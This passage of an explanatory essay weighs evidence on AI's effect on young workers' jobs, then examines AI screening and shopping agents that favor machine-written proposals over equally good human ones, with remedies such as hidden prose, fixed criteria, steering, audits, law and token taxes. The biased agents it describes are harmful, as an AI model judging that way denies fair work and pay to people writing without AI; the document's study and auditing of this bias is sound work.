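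Education matters more. Accounting for it halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the estimate is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. How to interpret this depends on why employment has worsened for graduates. Adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect if AI is good at exactly what colleges teach. But if the pandemic left graduates less prepared, the unadjusted estimate wrongly includes the effect of poorer schooling.

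Employment of young people in the most exposed jobs rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic rise. The remaining 17 or so took relative employment below its 2018 and 2019 level, which a return to normal can't explain.

It is also unclear whether the result holds for the whole country. In a large government survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was about 2 points, compared with 13 in the payroll data. The two estimates were close for professional, information and financial services (21 and 23 points) but differed for education, health and public administration. ADP's payroll sample overrepresents large firms, so some of the missing jobs may have moved to smaller ones.

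Other data support both sides. Using government data on hiring by industry, Tucker (2026) finds in *You're (not) Hired* that early-career hires fell in industries more exposed to AI across most of the economy, with a sudden drop when ChatGPT came out. But some trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic. A ProMarket analysis of Swedish job postings attributes the overall decline to interest rates, which Sweden's central bank began raising seven months before ChatGPT came out, and concludes that AI has changed who gets hired rather than how many people work.

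The New York Fed found that US postings for exposed jobs began to fall behind before 2022 and that the gap stopped growing after 2023. It considers this hard to reconcile with AI gradually displacing workers. But a steady gap in postings can produce a growing gap in employment, because each month of weaker hiring adds to the shortfall until the whole age group has turned over. That takes about four years for 22- to 25-year-olds. The timing of the postings is therefore evidence against AI as the original cause, but it doesn't rule out AI as a reason hiring hasn't recovered.

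AI adoption has also grown since the period that Iscenko and Curto Millet examined. Smith (2026) reports in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* that two-thirds of Texas firms surveyed in May 2026 said they used AI, up from 40% two years earlier. Interest rates probably explain much of the slump in 2022 and early 2023, and AI is a more plausible cause of the widening since then.

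### Why graduate unemployment has not jumped

If AI is closing entry-level jobs, unemployment should rise among people who have just left college. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for this rise in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They studied 22- to 25-year-olds who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer enrolled. They used only data from June, July and August, when unemployment in this group is usually almost two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

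Unemployment among young graduates did not jump in summer 2026 compared with the previous four summers. It also didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree. Fairlie and Wu then added graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one. This raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but the broader rate didn't increase significantly in 2026 either.

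The payroll study and this one can both be right, because they measure different things. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a warehouse instead reduces employment in exposed jobs but isn't unemployed. That graduate may still earn much less than a programmer, which the unemployment rate doesn't show. In the payroll sample, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%. The survey also reaches few recent graduates in any month, so a moderate rise in their unemployment could go undetected.

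The effect appears larger among people entering the labor force. According to the Dallas Fed, the share of young entrants who found work within their first month fell by more than three percentage points in the jobs most exposed to AI after November 2023, but held steady in the least exposed.

### Most of the slowdown lies outside exposed jobs

*Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, by two Richmond Fed economists (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026), examines job finding among all unemployed people. It mainly compares people who are almost always employed with people who also work regularly but lose jobs more often. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the job-finding rate fell 13 points for the first group and 2 points for the second. In the Great Recession, the falls were 19 and 10 points, so the recent slowdown has hit the first group unusually hard relative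 to the second. Since 2023, it has been worst for people in the first group whose occupations are exposed to AI.

But few unemployed people belong to that group. In *Aggregate or Structural?*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) split the national decline since July 2023 among groups of workers. People in less exposed occupations accounted for about half of it, and steadily employed people in exposed occupations for at most a third. Even if AI had caused that group's entire decline, most of the national decline would need another explanation.

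### Two causes of a low job-finding rate

The competing explanations so far all concern how many people employers want to hire. A person can also stay unemployed because the available jobs keep going to someone else. If real screeners prefer machine-written text as strongly as the models did in Xu and colleagues' résumé experiment, people who write their own applications will take longer to find work.

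Replacement and bias can look similar in employment data. In an invented example, 1,000 equally qualified writers look for work every month, half of them with AI help, and employers fill 200 jobs. Later, either employers need only 150 writers, or their screeners make AI-assisted applicants 1.6 times as likely to be hired as unassisted ones, or both.

| Situation | Jobs filled | Job-finding rate, unassisted | Job-finding rate, AI-assisted | Job-finding rate, everyone |
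|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Fewer jobs, impartial screeners | 150 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Same jobs, biased screeners | 200 | 15% | 25% | 20% |
| Fewer jobs, biased screeners | 150 | 12% | 18% | 15% |

An unassisted writer's chances fall from 20% to 15% whether the jobs disappear or the screeners are biased. The two cases differ only in the other columns. Bias that favors some human applicants over others changes who is hired but not necessarily how many, so it can't easily explain a fall in the job-finding rate for everyone.

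It could still lower the total if screeners reject so many suitable people that jobs stay open. Economists describe hiring with a matching function, and a simple version is:

job-finding rate = A × √(V/U)

The job-finding rate can be modeled as A × √(V/U), where V is the number of vacancies, U is the number of unemployed people, and A measures how well employers and job seekers find each other. Suppose A is 20% and there is one vacancy per unemployed person, so the job-finding rate is 20%. With U unchanged, the rate drops to 15% if vacancies fall by 44%, or if A falls to 15% while vacancies stay the same. Labor substitution reduces V. Screening that wrongly rejects people reduces A, and vacancies then stay open longer.

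A low value of A doesn't prove that screeners are biased, because A also falls when job seekers lack the skills employers want or when a flood of applications slows hiring. Vacancy counts can also overstate how much employers plan to hire. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research in which generative AI led employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them.

The payroll evidence points mainly to fewer jobs. Hiring rates have fallen since 2022 in every age group, in both exposed and less exposed work. If screeners had only moved jobs from young applicants to experienced ones, employment of experienced workers should have grown faster in exposed occupations than in others. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed occupation groups grew by about 10%, within the range of 5% to 16% for less exposed jobs across the age groups.

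This doesn't show that screening is fair. Payroll records and the household survey don't cover how people wrote their applications or whether a person or an AI read them, so unassisted applicants could be losing many jobs to AI-assisted ones without it appearing in these data. The Richmond Fed's result would even fit such a bias if people who had held one job for years were less used to applying with AI. That difference is a guess, but an investigator could check it by asking unemployed people how they write their applications.

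### Figures that would separate the causes

Applications per hire can rise because there are fewer jobs or because each person applies more often. If the 1,000 writers each send 10 applications a month and employers fill 200 jobs, there are 50 applications per hire. The figure rises to 67 if the number of jobs falls to 150, and to 100 if AI tools lead each writer to send 20 applications, although nobody's chances have changed in the second case. An investigator therefore needs to know how many applications each person sends. Even then, they can't detect bias from this figure, because a biased screener can hire the same number of people from the same applications as an unbiased one.

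An investigator can look for bias by comparing employers that use AI screening with employers that don't. Suppose that 8% of unassisted applicants and 10% of AI-assisted applicants get interviews when people read the applications, but 6% and 12% do when a model reads them. The two-point gap among human readers may reflect clearer writing or stronger applicants. The gap is four points wider when a model reads the applications, which suggests that the model is biased, provided that similar people apply to both kinds of employer. A fall in the number of jobs would reduce everyone's chances but wouldn't by itself favor AI-assisted applicants.

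Employers that adopt AI screening may differ from the rest in other ways, such as being quicker to replace staff or attracting applicants who are better at using AI. The comparison is more reliable if one large employer introduces the screener office by office in random order.

Finally, the investigator should find out what happened to each job. The employer may have hired an AI-assisted applicant, hired an unassisted one, given the work to an AI system, or dropped the work. The table shows how each cause would change these figures if it acted alone.

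| Figure | AI replaces workers | Screeners are biased among human applicants | Ordinary slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacancies | Fall, mostly for work AI can do | Stay the same, or stay open longer | Fall, including for work AI can't do |
| Total hires | Fall | Stay about the same, unless jobs go unfilled | Fall |
| Applications per hire, if each person sends as many as before | Rise | Stay about the same, unless jobs go unfilled | Rise |
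| Gap between AI-assisted and unassisted applicants | Stays about the same | Widens where AI screens | Stays about the same |
| Employer's output | Holds steady or grows with fewer people | Stays about the same | Falls |
| Who does the work | An AI system | Another applicant | Often nobody |

An investigator who finds that an AI system does the work still doesn't know which cause is responsible. If an agent working for the garden-supply firm picked an AI service over an equally good writer who charged no more, the cause would be AI-favoring bias, but the employment data would look the same as under labor substitution. To tell them apart, the investigator would have to compare the price and quality of the two offers.

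## Choosing remedies for AI-favoring bias

If an investigator compares the offers and finds that an agent has been passing over people whose work was as good and as cheap as the machine's, the simplest response is to do nothing and let the biased buyer lose out to competitors. If that fails, a market operator can fix the agent, sellers can get help with their writing, and some people can take legal action.

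### Will competition remove the bias?

Gary Becker's argument for waiting is that biased buyers pay for their bias. When the copywriter's offer is $10 better than the AI service's, an agent with a bias b of 0.8 raises the service's chance of winning from 37.8% to 57.4%, so about 20 more jobs in every 100 go to the worse offer. Each of those jobs costs the retailer an extra $10, or about $2 per job averaged over all jobs. A rival retailer with an impartial agent has lower costs, can charge less for its shoes, and should gradually take customers from the biased one.

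This works only if the bias leaves the buyer worse off. When the two offers are equally good, a biased choice doesn't hurt the retailer, but the copywriter still loses 19 jobs in 100.

It also requires some buyers to be impartial. All five models in the original paired-choice test favored GPT-4's product descriptions, so a retailer that switched to another vendor's model would probably get the same bias. A vendor could build an impartial agent but would have to sell it to buyers, who may never notice a loss of $2 per job. Sellers have more reason to want such an agent, but buyers choose which agent to use.

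Discrimination can also survive in economic models of markets with frictions, such as the time and effort of finding a match. *An equilibrium search-matching model of discrimination* (Rosen, 1992) models firms that hire with incomplete information about workers. Discrimination was the only stable outcome in the model, even if nobody had a taste for it. The disfavored workers earned less, stayed unemployed longer and had to meet stricter requirements. An agent that chooses from short proposals also has incomplete information.

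Lang, Manove and Dickens (2005), in *Racial Discrimination in Labor Markets with Posted Wage Offers*, showed that a bias that only breaks ties can greatly reduce wages. In their model, each employer posts a wage that it must pay to whomever it hires, and each worker applies for one job. An employer with equally good applicants picks a white worker over a Black one. Black workers therefore avoid jobs likely to attract white applicants, and some employers attract them with wages too low to interest white workers. The two groups end up at different firms. Becker's correction can't work because an employer can't hire Black workers for less than the wage it posted.

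Something similar could happen on a marketplace where clients post fixed fees. Suppose that half of the freelancers write their proposals with AI, there is one freelancer per job on average, and each finished job is worth $100 to the client. The equations from Lang and colleagues then give these results:

| Outcome | Agents break ties at random | Agents give ties to AI-assisted freelancers |
|---|---|---|
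| Fee in jobs that AI-assisted freelancers take | $58 | $46 |
| Fee in jobs that unassisted freelancers take | $58 | $25 |
| Client's average profit per job posted | $26 | $41 |
| Share of jobs filled | 63% | 62% |

Even the favored freelancers earn less, because the cheap unassisted labor draws clients away from the better-paid jobs. Clients as a group make more money, so they have no financial reason to fix their agents.

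The gap would probably be smaller in a real marketplace. Unassisted freelancers would buy a writing tool if the gap were much larger than the tool's price, and those who set their own fees could also offer a discount to overcome the bias. The model fits competition between people better than competition with an AI service, which can take any number of jobs at once.

The result also depends on ties being common. Lang and colleagues note that it doesn't hold if both groups are equally good and equally varied and each applicant suits each job to a slightly different degree, because exact ties then almost never happen. But an agent that scores proposals from 1 to 10 creates ties between proposals that differ slightly. If the agent broke these ties at random, the client would lose almost nothing and this form of the bias would disappear.

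Waiting can also let the harm spread. Lang and Kahn-Lang Spitzer (2020), in *Race Discrimination*, argue that disparities and discrimination reinforce each other, and that a disparity in one area can affect discrimination in another. For example, a copywriter who loses jobs to a biased agent may then look like a worse risk to a lender. They also caution that we know little about how much of the disparity between groups comes from discrimination, so an operator shouldn't assume that fixing the agent will close the whole gap.

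### Hide or standardize the prose

If the agent favors machine-written prose, the most direct remedy is to hide the prose from it. The marketplace can ask every seller to fill in a form with the price, delivery date, number of revisions and relevant past jobs, and show the agent only the form. If sellers have already written free text, another model can extract the same facts, as GPT-4 did for the product test by Laurito and colleagues.

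A milder version rewrites all the proposals in one style. This cut self-preference by more than half in one pair of models that Chen and colleagues tested. But models wrote all the answers in that test, so the effect on a preference for machine prose over human prose could be larger or smaller.

Extraction can go wrong if the model misses facts in human writing that it would catch in machine writing. The copywriter might mention her experience with footwear in an anecdote, while her rival's model puts the same fact in a bullet point. The operator can check for this by running a human and a machine version of the same proposal through extraction. If the extracted forms differ, the bias has moved from the choice to the extraction. If they match but the agent still favors AI sellers, the cause is something else, such as a label or faster replies.

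When a client is buying writing, hiding the prose also hides evidence of its quality. A copywriter should therefore be able to submit samples of her work, which the client's staff could judge without knowing who or what wrote them.

### Score fixed criteria

The operator can also leave the prose visible but limit the criteria the model uses to judge proposals. The client sets the criteria and their weights before any proposals arrive, the model scores each proposal separately, and an ordinary program adds up the scores. Because the model never sees two proposals together, their order can't affect the scores.

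The criteria should concern checkable facts. For example, "includes two samples for similar products" leaves less room for style to affect the score than "communicates professionally". Even checkable criteria can favor machine prose. The scoring guide in the physics study by Liu and colleagues may have done so by rewarding detailed tool lists and timelines.

The operator can find a criterion that favors machine writing by comparing how human and machine versions of the same proposal score on each criterion. If the machine version scores higher mainly on "understands the brief", the operator knows to rewrite that criterion. Very small differences in total score may be noise, so the operator could also treat proposals within a narrow margin as tied and choose among them at random.

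### Use several judges

A panel of models can cancel out biases that differ from one model to the next, but it can make a shared bias worse. Suppose three models judge two equally good proposals independently, and each picks the machine-written one 70% of the time. The chance that at least two of them pick it is:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78%

A majority vote among three judges turns a 70% preference into a 78% one. Choosing one of the three at random for each decision would keep it at 70%.

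The vote that Xu and colleagues tried on résumé summaries reduced the bias because they added two small models that had shown little or no bias. An operator should therefore test each judge alone before putting it on a panel, and check that the panel still recognizes clearly better offers. People who know the work could also serve as judges, at least for close decisions, though they cost more and may have biases of their own.

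### Change the model itself

If the agent's input and scoring can't be fixed, its developer can try to change how the agent judges. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to do this. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, chose between its own summaries of news articles and GPT-3.5's. A majority vote of three outside models decided which summary was better, and the researchers checked 283 of those decisions by hand.

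They mainly tested steering, which changes a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while it processes text. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at one stage of the computation. They built the vectors in two ways:

- Averaging: take the model's average activations when it chose fairly and subtract its average activations when it wrongly chose its own summary.
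- Optimization: start with a vector and keep adjusting it until the model becomes more likely to give the unbiased answer.

They also fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on examples of right and wrong choices. The table shows how each method changed the model's decisions when it had no information about who had written the summaries. The last column applies these rates to an invented set of 100 choices: 20 in which the model wrongly picks its own summary, 40 in which it rightly does so, and 40 in which it rightly picks the other one.

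| Method | Wrong self-choices it corrects | Right self-choices it overturns | Right choices of the other summary it overturns | Right choices out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80 |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% | 82 |
| Steering by averaging | 97% | 87% | 23% | 55 |
| Steering by optimization | 97% | 47% | 50% | 61 |

Steering corrected nearly all the wrong choices, but in this example it would make the judge much less accurate. The averaging vector overturned right self-choices almost as often as wrong ones, so it seems to have mostly made the model reject its own summaries, whatever their quality. Fine-tuning corrected only half of the wrong choices but did far less damage.

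Barzdukas and colleagues also tried warning the model about self-preference in its prompt. The warning corrected none of the wrong choices, but according to their figures it overturned at least 88% of the right ones. An operator shouldn't rely on such an instruction without testing it, even though a similar one helped one of the three models that Xu and colleagues tested.

These results concern a small model's preference for its own text over another model's. A developer trying to reduce a preference for machine prose over human prose would need examples of both, including many in which the machine-written offer is better. Otherwise the agent might learn to prefer human prose regardless of quality, and the retailer would get worse copy. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, so an operator that rents a model over the internet would usually have to ask the vendor to do it.

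### Run regular audits

The operator needs to run a paired-choice audit before and after any repair to find out whether it worked. The audit should compare real proposals from the marketplace with several machine-written versions of each that contain the same facts, and present every pair in both orders. Laurito and colleagues used a single selection prompt for each kind of item and suggested that others vary it. An operator should start with the exact prompt its agent uses, then try a few others that clients might write.

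The audit also needs enough pairs to detect a bias. If an impartial agent would pick the machine version half of the time, and each pair gives one independent result, the operator needs about 780 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a rate of 55%, or about 190 pairs for a rate of 60%. A comparison with human judges needs more pairs, because their choices vary too.

Some pairs should contain one plainly better offer, the human version in half of them and the machine version in the other half. A repair has failed if the agent still favors machine prose between equal offers or now picks the worse offer more often. In the steering experiment, an audit of only the biased choices would have reported 97% success.

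The operator should repeat the audit whenever the vendor updates the model or the operator changes the prompt, and use new pairs each time so that nobody can tune the agent to the old ones. It should also publish the results, because copywriters who have heard that agents prefer machine prose might otherwise stay away from a marketplace that has already fixed the problem. In a similar case modeled by Lang and colleagues, workers who merely believe that employers discriminate avoid the better-paid jobs, so they never find out whether they were right.

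### Give everyone AI writing help

A marketplace could offer all sellers the same free writing tool instead of repairing the agent. If everyone used it, the agent could no longer favor one person over another for having machine-written prose. Sellers could get the tool quickly, even if the buyer who owns the agent won't change it.

Without free access, each seller has to pay the gate tax, and much of that spending achieves nothing. Suppose a good tool costs 50 cents per proposal and all forty freelancers who bid for the shoe retailer's job use it. Together they spend $20 on a job that pays $60, and if their proposals were equally good before they used the tool, each still has a one in forty chance of winning. If the marketplace provides the tool for free, it bears this cost instead and may recover it through higher fees.

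A free tool removes only the price barrier to AI help. Laurito and colleagues point out that people may also lack the social or cultural resources to get good help, and that the bias may be strongest against those with the least access to it. An operator should therefore check who uses the tool and whether the gap in shortlisting closes.

Free writing help does nothing for a person who loses because the agent prefers machine sellers. It can also make proposals less informative, as happened on the freelance marketplace where applications stopped indicating ability. Once almost nobody writes without AI, an operator can no longer detect the bias from the marketplace's records, because few unassisted proposals are left to compare. An operator that offers writing help should therefore keep a set of older human-written proposals for its audits.

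### What the law protects

US employment law prohibits discrimination based on listed characteristics, such as race, sex, age and disability. The list doesn't include being human or writing without AI. An applicant who writes without AI would probably need an indirect argument, for example that older people use AI less and are therefore disadvantaged by a preference for machine prose. A freelancer like the copywriter may not be able to use even this argument, since these laws mostly cover employees.

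*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California, shows how hard it can be to prove that hiring software discriminates. More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The plaintiffs want to represent applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability, and more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to reject the proposed classes and break up the age group. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027, and the court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that a judge has also allowed claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there.

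Workday argues that employers make the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data contained no ages. An applicant who didn't use AI would face a similar problem, since employers rarely know which applications were written with AI.

Workday adds that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This comparison provides little evidence about bias, because people who join such a lawsuit have usually been rejected. Finding out whether the feature raised the rejection rate would require comparing all applicants at both kinds of employer.

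New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent audit of automated hiring tools, but the audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, so it can miss bias toward AI-assisted applicants. Suppose a tool gives interviews to 12% of AI-assisted applicants and 6% of unassisted ones, and half of the men and half of the women use AI. Men and women would both have an interview rate of 9%, so the audit would find no difference by sex even though unassisted applicants have half the chance of an interview. In *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, Mills (2026) reports that penalties under the law reach $1,500 per violation per day, but that a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found problems with its enforcement. Mills also describes a Connecticut law, in effect since October 2026, that stops employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims.

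Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, gives some rights to everyone, whatever group they belong to. The state repealed its earlier AI Act and replaced it with this law on May 14, 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers technology that makes, guides or assists important decisions about people, including hiring, if the output has more than a trivial influence on the result (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The law can therefore cover a tool that only ranks applicants for a human recruiter.

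A rejected applicant must receive a plain-language explanation of the decision and of the technology's role in it. According to 葉 (2026), in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, a Taiwanese news report, the employer has 30 days to provide this, and the applicant can ask for meaningful human review. That review could help an unassisted applicant if the reviewer doesn't favor machine prose as the model does. But the applicant can correct only factual errors, not the score, and the law doesn't forbid a preference for machine prose.

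Individuals also can't sue under the Colorado law. The attorney general enforces it, and until 2030 companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation unless it was knowing or repeated. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) notes that the attorney general plans to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". An unintended preference for machine prose is therefore unlikely to be an early target. The Chamber, a business lobby, objects that the plan isn't binding and wants at least a year's delay.

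California's rules, which take effect on the same day, are narrower. They apply when a business uses a system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement, so they wouldn't cover a shortlist that a recruiter properly reviews. When the rules apply, the business must generally offer an opt-out or an appeal to a human. Zweifel-Keegan describes an exception for tools that only assess an applicant's ability to do the job, provided that they work for that purpose and don't discriminate unlawfully. An audit showing that a tool's scores depend on who wrote the prose could help an applicant argue that the tool doesn't work.

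The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. It requires risk management, suitable accuracy and human oversight, and gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. These protections don't depend on belonging to a listed group, and the high-risk category includes access to self-employment, which may help freelancers. But the Act doesn't explicitly ban favoring machine-written applications. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for hiring systems, so employers and applicants need to check which date applies.

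None of these hiring rules covers ordinary shopping. If an AI shopping agent passes over a shoemaker because she wrote her own product descriptions, the rules give her no right to an explanation or a human review.

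## Choosing remedies for labor substitution and for mixed cases

Correcting an agent's bias toward AI doesn't help the copywriter with the garden-supply firm, because an impartial buyer also prefers a $5 text to an equally good $10 one. A government can help her find other work, pay her, give her a share of what AI earns, or make replacing her more expensive.

### Retraining and wage insurance

Retraining moves people into work that AI does less well or less cheaply. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes two modest proposals in the US Congress. One would study a rapid retraining program for workers displaced by AI. The other would give employers a tax credit for 30% of what they spend on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year. The copywriter would get nothing from the credit because she has no employer.

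A credit like this can also pay for training that doesn't help workers keep a job. In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, the economist Raghuram Rajan suggests letting the employer use only a third of the credit for each year the worker stays employed, at that firm or another. The employer would then have a reason to choose training that leads to lasting work.

The main objection to retraining is that AI may also take over the new trade. Kulveit and colleagues add that people and firms invest less in a skill once they expect AI to acquire it. Rajan also expects several rounds of displacement, so he wants firms to retrain workers periodically.

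Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference if their next job pays less. The US has tried it for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade. According to the New York Fed, workers aged 50 or older could receive up to half of their wage loss for up to two years, without having to retrain. Someone who went from $40 an hour to $30 would get up to $5 an hour.

Hyman and Kovak, with Adam Leive, used the wage insurance program's age limit to measure its effect. Eligible workers were more likely to have a job in the short run and earned more in total over the long run, and the program paid for itself. These results ease a concern raised in NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* that such payments could push people into unsuitable jobs and leave them with low wages afterward. An earlier study of Virginia, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues,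 2021), found that wage insurance and the program's training may have similar long-run effects.

But trade had displaced these workers from particular industries, and other employers still needed them. If AI lowers pay in most of the jobs open to the copywriter, her loss will last longer than two years of payments.

### Cash transfers

In October 2026, Senate Democrats introduced a bill to set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits and cover more kinds of workers. Benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). AI could do a lot of harm without triggering that extension, because a graduate who settles for a warehouse job doesn't count as unemployed.

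A universal basic income would reach that graduate, because it pays everyone the same amount whether or not they work. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) object in *The AI Layoff Trap* that it does nothing to slow automation, since a firm still saves just as much by replacing a worker. They accept that a basic income would raise living standards, and they don't claim that their result applies to every version of it.

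Paying for transfers is harder when wages are falling, because governments rely heavily on taxing labor. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive the largest share of output that a government can raise this way:

maximum share = L / (1 + ε × L)

L is labor's share of output, and ε measures how strongly people cut back on work when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when labor's share is 60%, but under 10% when labor's share is 10%. In the second case, large transfers would need another source of money, such as AI companies' profits or a tax on AI use.

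### Shared ownership of AI

People who own part of the AI industry gain when it grows, even if their wages fall. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans a stake in the companies through shares. *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026) argues that a tax is the best way to make the public a co-owner.

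Korinek and Lockwood see public ownership as a kind of insurance. If AI stalls, the shares earn little but people still have their wages, and if AI transforms the economy, the shares are likely to earn more.

The fund would have to be enormous to replace wages. If it held $2 trillion in shares and paid out 4% a year, each of about 340 million Americans would get roughly $235 a year. Paying everyone the $2,400 a year that the garden-supply firm paid the copywriter would take a fund of about $20 trillion.

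Investors may also doubt that a one-time tax will be the last, and invest less as a result. Korinek and Lockwood consider such a tax impractical for this reason. They suggest that governments use ordinary tax revenue to buy shares, or that AI companies commit in advance to sharing exceptional profits.

A government with such a fund must also choose between saving the proceeds and paying them out. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds that saving them builds public ownership, while paying them out reduces inequality sooner but leaves the public with no stake.

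### The token tax

AI companies measure usage in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) argues for a token tax, a surcharge on model use at the point of sale. At a 10% rate, a company that bills a customer $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. The tax would go to the customer's country, so countries without AI companies would benefit too, and a company couldn't avoid it by moving its data centers.

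A company might report fewer tokens than it sold. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud provider running the model check the count. If that failed, the provider would apply a standard rate based on typical use, much as Norway has done to limit tax evasion. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model generates its output. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that only this last method would work today. A firm that runs a free model on its own computers would escape all three methods, so the researchers also suggest an international registry of advanced chips.

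They prefer taxing tokens to taxing computation, because the computation tax on the same text would halve if a model became twice as efficient. But this advantage depends on charging a fixed amount per token, since a tax of 10% of the price also shrinks if efficiency makes tokens cheaper. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* favors taxing AI companies' revenue, which follows the value of the service more closely than a token count does.

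A current bill combines the two. The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which three House Democrats introduced in August, would charge large AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is higher. The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%. The money would pay for jobs in areas such as housing construction, child care and elder care, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from the office of Rep. Greg Casar. The bill will lapse in January 2027, when this Congress ends, unless it passes first.

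Casar writes in The American Prospect that an AI tax should both slow job losses and fund new jobs. At the starting rates, it would do little to slow job losses. An employer who pays a worker $50,000 a year also pays about $3,800 in payroll taxes. If $10,000 worth of tokens could replace that worker, a 2% tax would add only $200.

Even a high rate would change little for some work. The garden-supply firm's $5 text uses only 12.5 cents' worth of tokens, so a 100% token tax would add another 12.5 cents.

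Irwin and colleagues would go further and exempt business use. They follow Korinek and Lockwood, who argue that as long as people are still the main consumers, a tax on the tools firms use would distort production. But neither the shoe retailer nor the garden-supply firm would then pay the tax, so it could only raise money to support the copywriter, not protect her work. A job seeker would pay the tax when using a chatbot to polish a résumé, but the employer would not pay it when using a model to screen that résumé. Irwin and colleagues recognize that more expensive AI could widen the digital divide.

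Rajan would tax firms' use of AI, because US employers pay social security contributions for workers but not for AI. He would start with a low rate and raise it with experience. This design is better for slowing substitution, but it gives up some of the efficiency that the exemption protects.

Critics also warn that AI companies would innovate less if they were taxed, and that the US might retaliate against countries that taxed them, as it threatened to do over digital services taxes. Irwin and colleagues reply that governments could exempt small companies, phase the tax in once AI profits become very large, and act together to make retaliation harder.

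### The argument from oil states

Irwin and colleagues support the token tax partly by comparing AI with oil. A government that relies on oil income doesn't depend on its citizens' work, so it has less reason to look after them. They expect the same of governments that rely on AI profits, so they want the tax in place before that dependence develops.

Their examples are Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, where they say most citizens live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, which have high average incomes by world standards. The two monarchies are better evidence for a different worry, that a state can pay its citizens well and still give them little say in government.

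Norway is a harder case for the argument because it is a rich democracy, even though Irwin and colleagues also class it as an oil-funded state. Oil income alone therefore doesn't make a government neglect its people. But Norway was already a democracy with a broad tax base when it found oil, which supports their advice to act early.

The comparison also raises a problem for the token tax, because a government that relied on it would depend on AI income. Irwin's October 2026 talk, *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration*, presented the tax as a check on concentrated power. A tax on consumers does give the government some reason to care whether people can afford to buy things, but that reason weakens if people live on government payments. If someone spends a $100 payment on AI services with a 10% tax, the government gets back only about $9 and has to get the other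 $91 elsewhere. An early token tax would therefore protect people only if later governments couldn't easily redirect the money.

### Slowing automation

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that firms can automate so much that even they end up worse off. Workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces a worker reduces spending on its own and its rivals' products.

Suppose seven firms share a market, and each pays a worker $100 for a task that AI can do for $80. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half of their income in this market. Each replacement then removes $35 of spending, or $5 per firm. A firm that replaces a worker saves $20 and loses $5 in sales, so it gains $15, while the other six firms lose $30 between them. If all seven do the same, each saves $20 but loses $35 in sales.

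Voluntary restraint fails because replacing workers is profitable for a firm regardless of what other firms do. A tax on profits doesn't help, since it takes the same share of profit whether or not the firm automates. Retraining and wage insurance help partly, because they restore some of the spending lost when workers are replaced.

In this model, only a tax on each automated task solves the whole problem. The tax should be $30, the loss that automating one task causes the other firms. No firm would then replace the worker, because the tax would exceed the $20 saving. If AI could do the task for $30 instead of $80, each firm would still automate after paying the tax, and all seven would be better off. A legal cap on automation would be cruder, because it could block the replacement that benefits the firms as well as the one that harms them.

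The model leaves out the cost of running such a tax, which could be high. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that it is hard to define which activities count as AI. The garden-supply firm stopped ordering but never laid anyone off, and a new company that used AI from the start would have no replaced workers to count.

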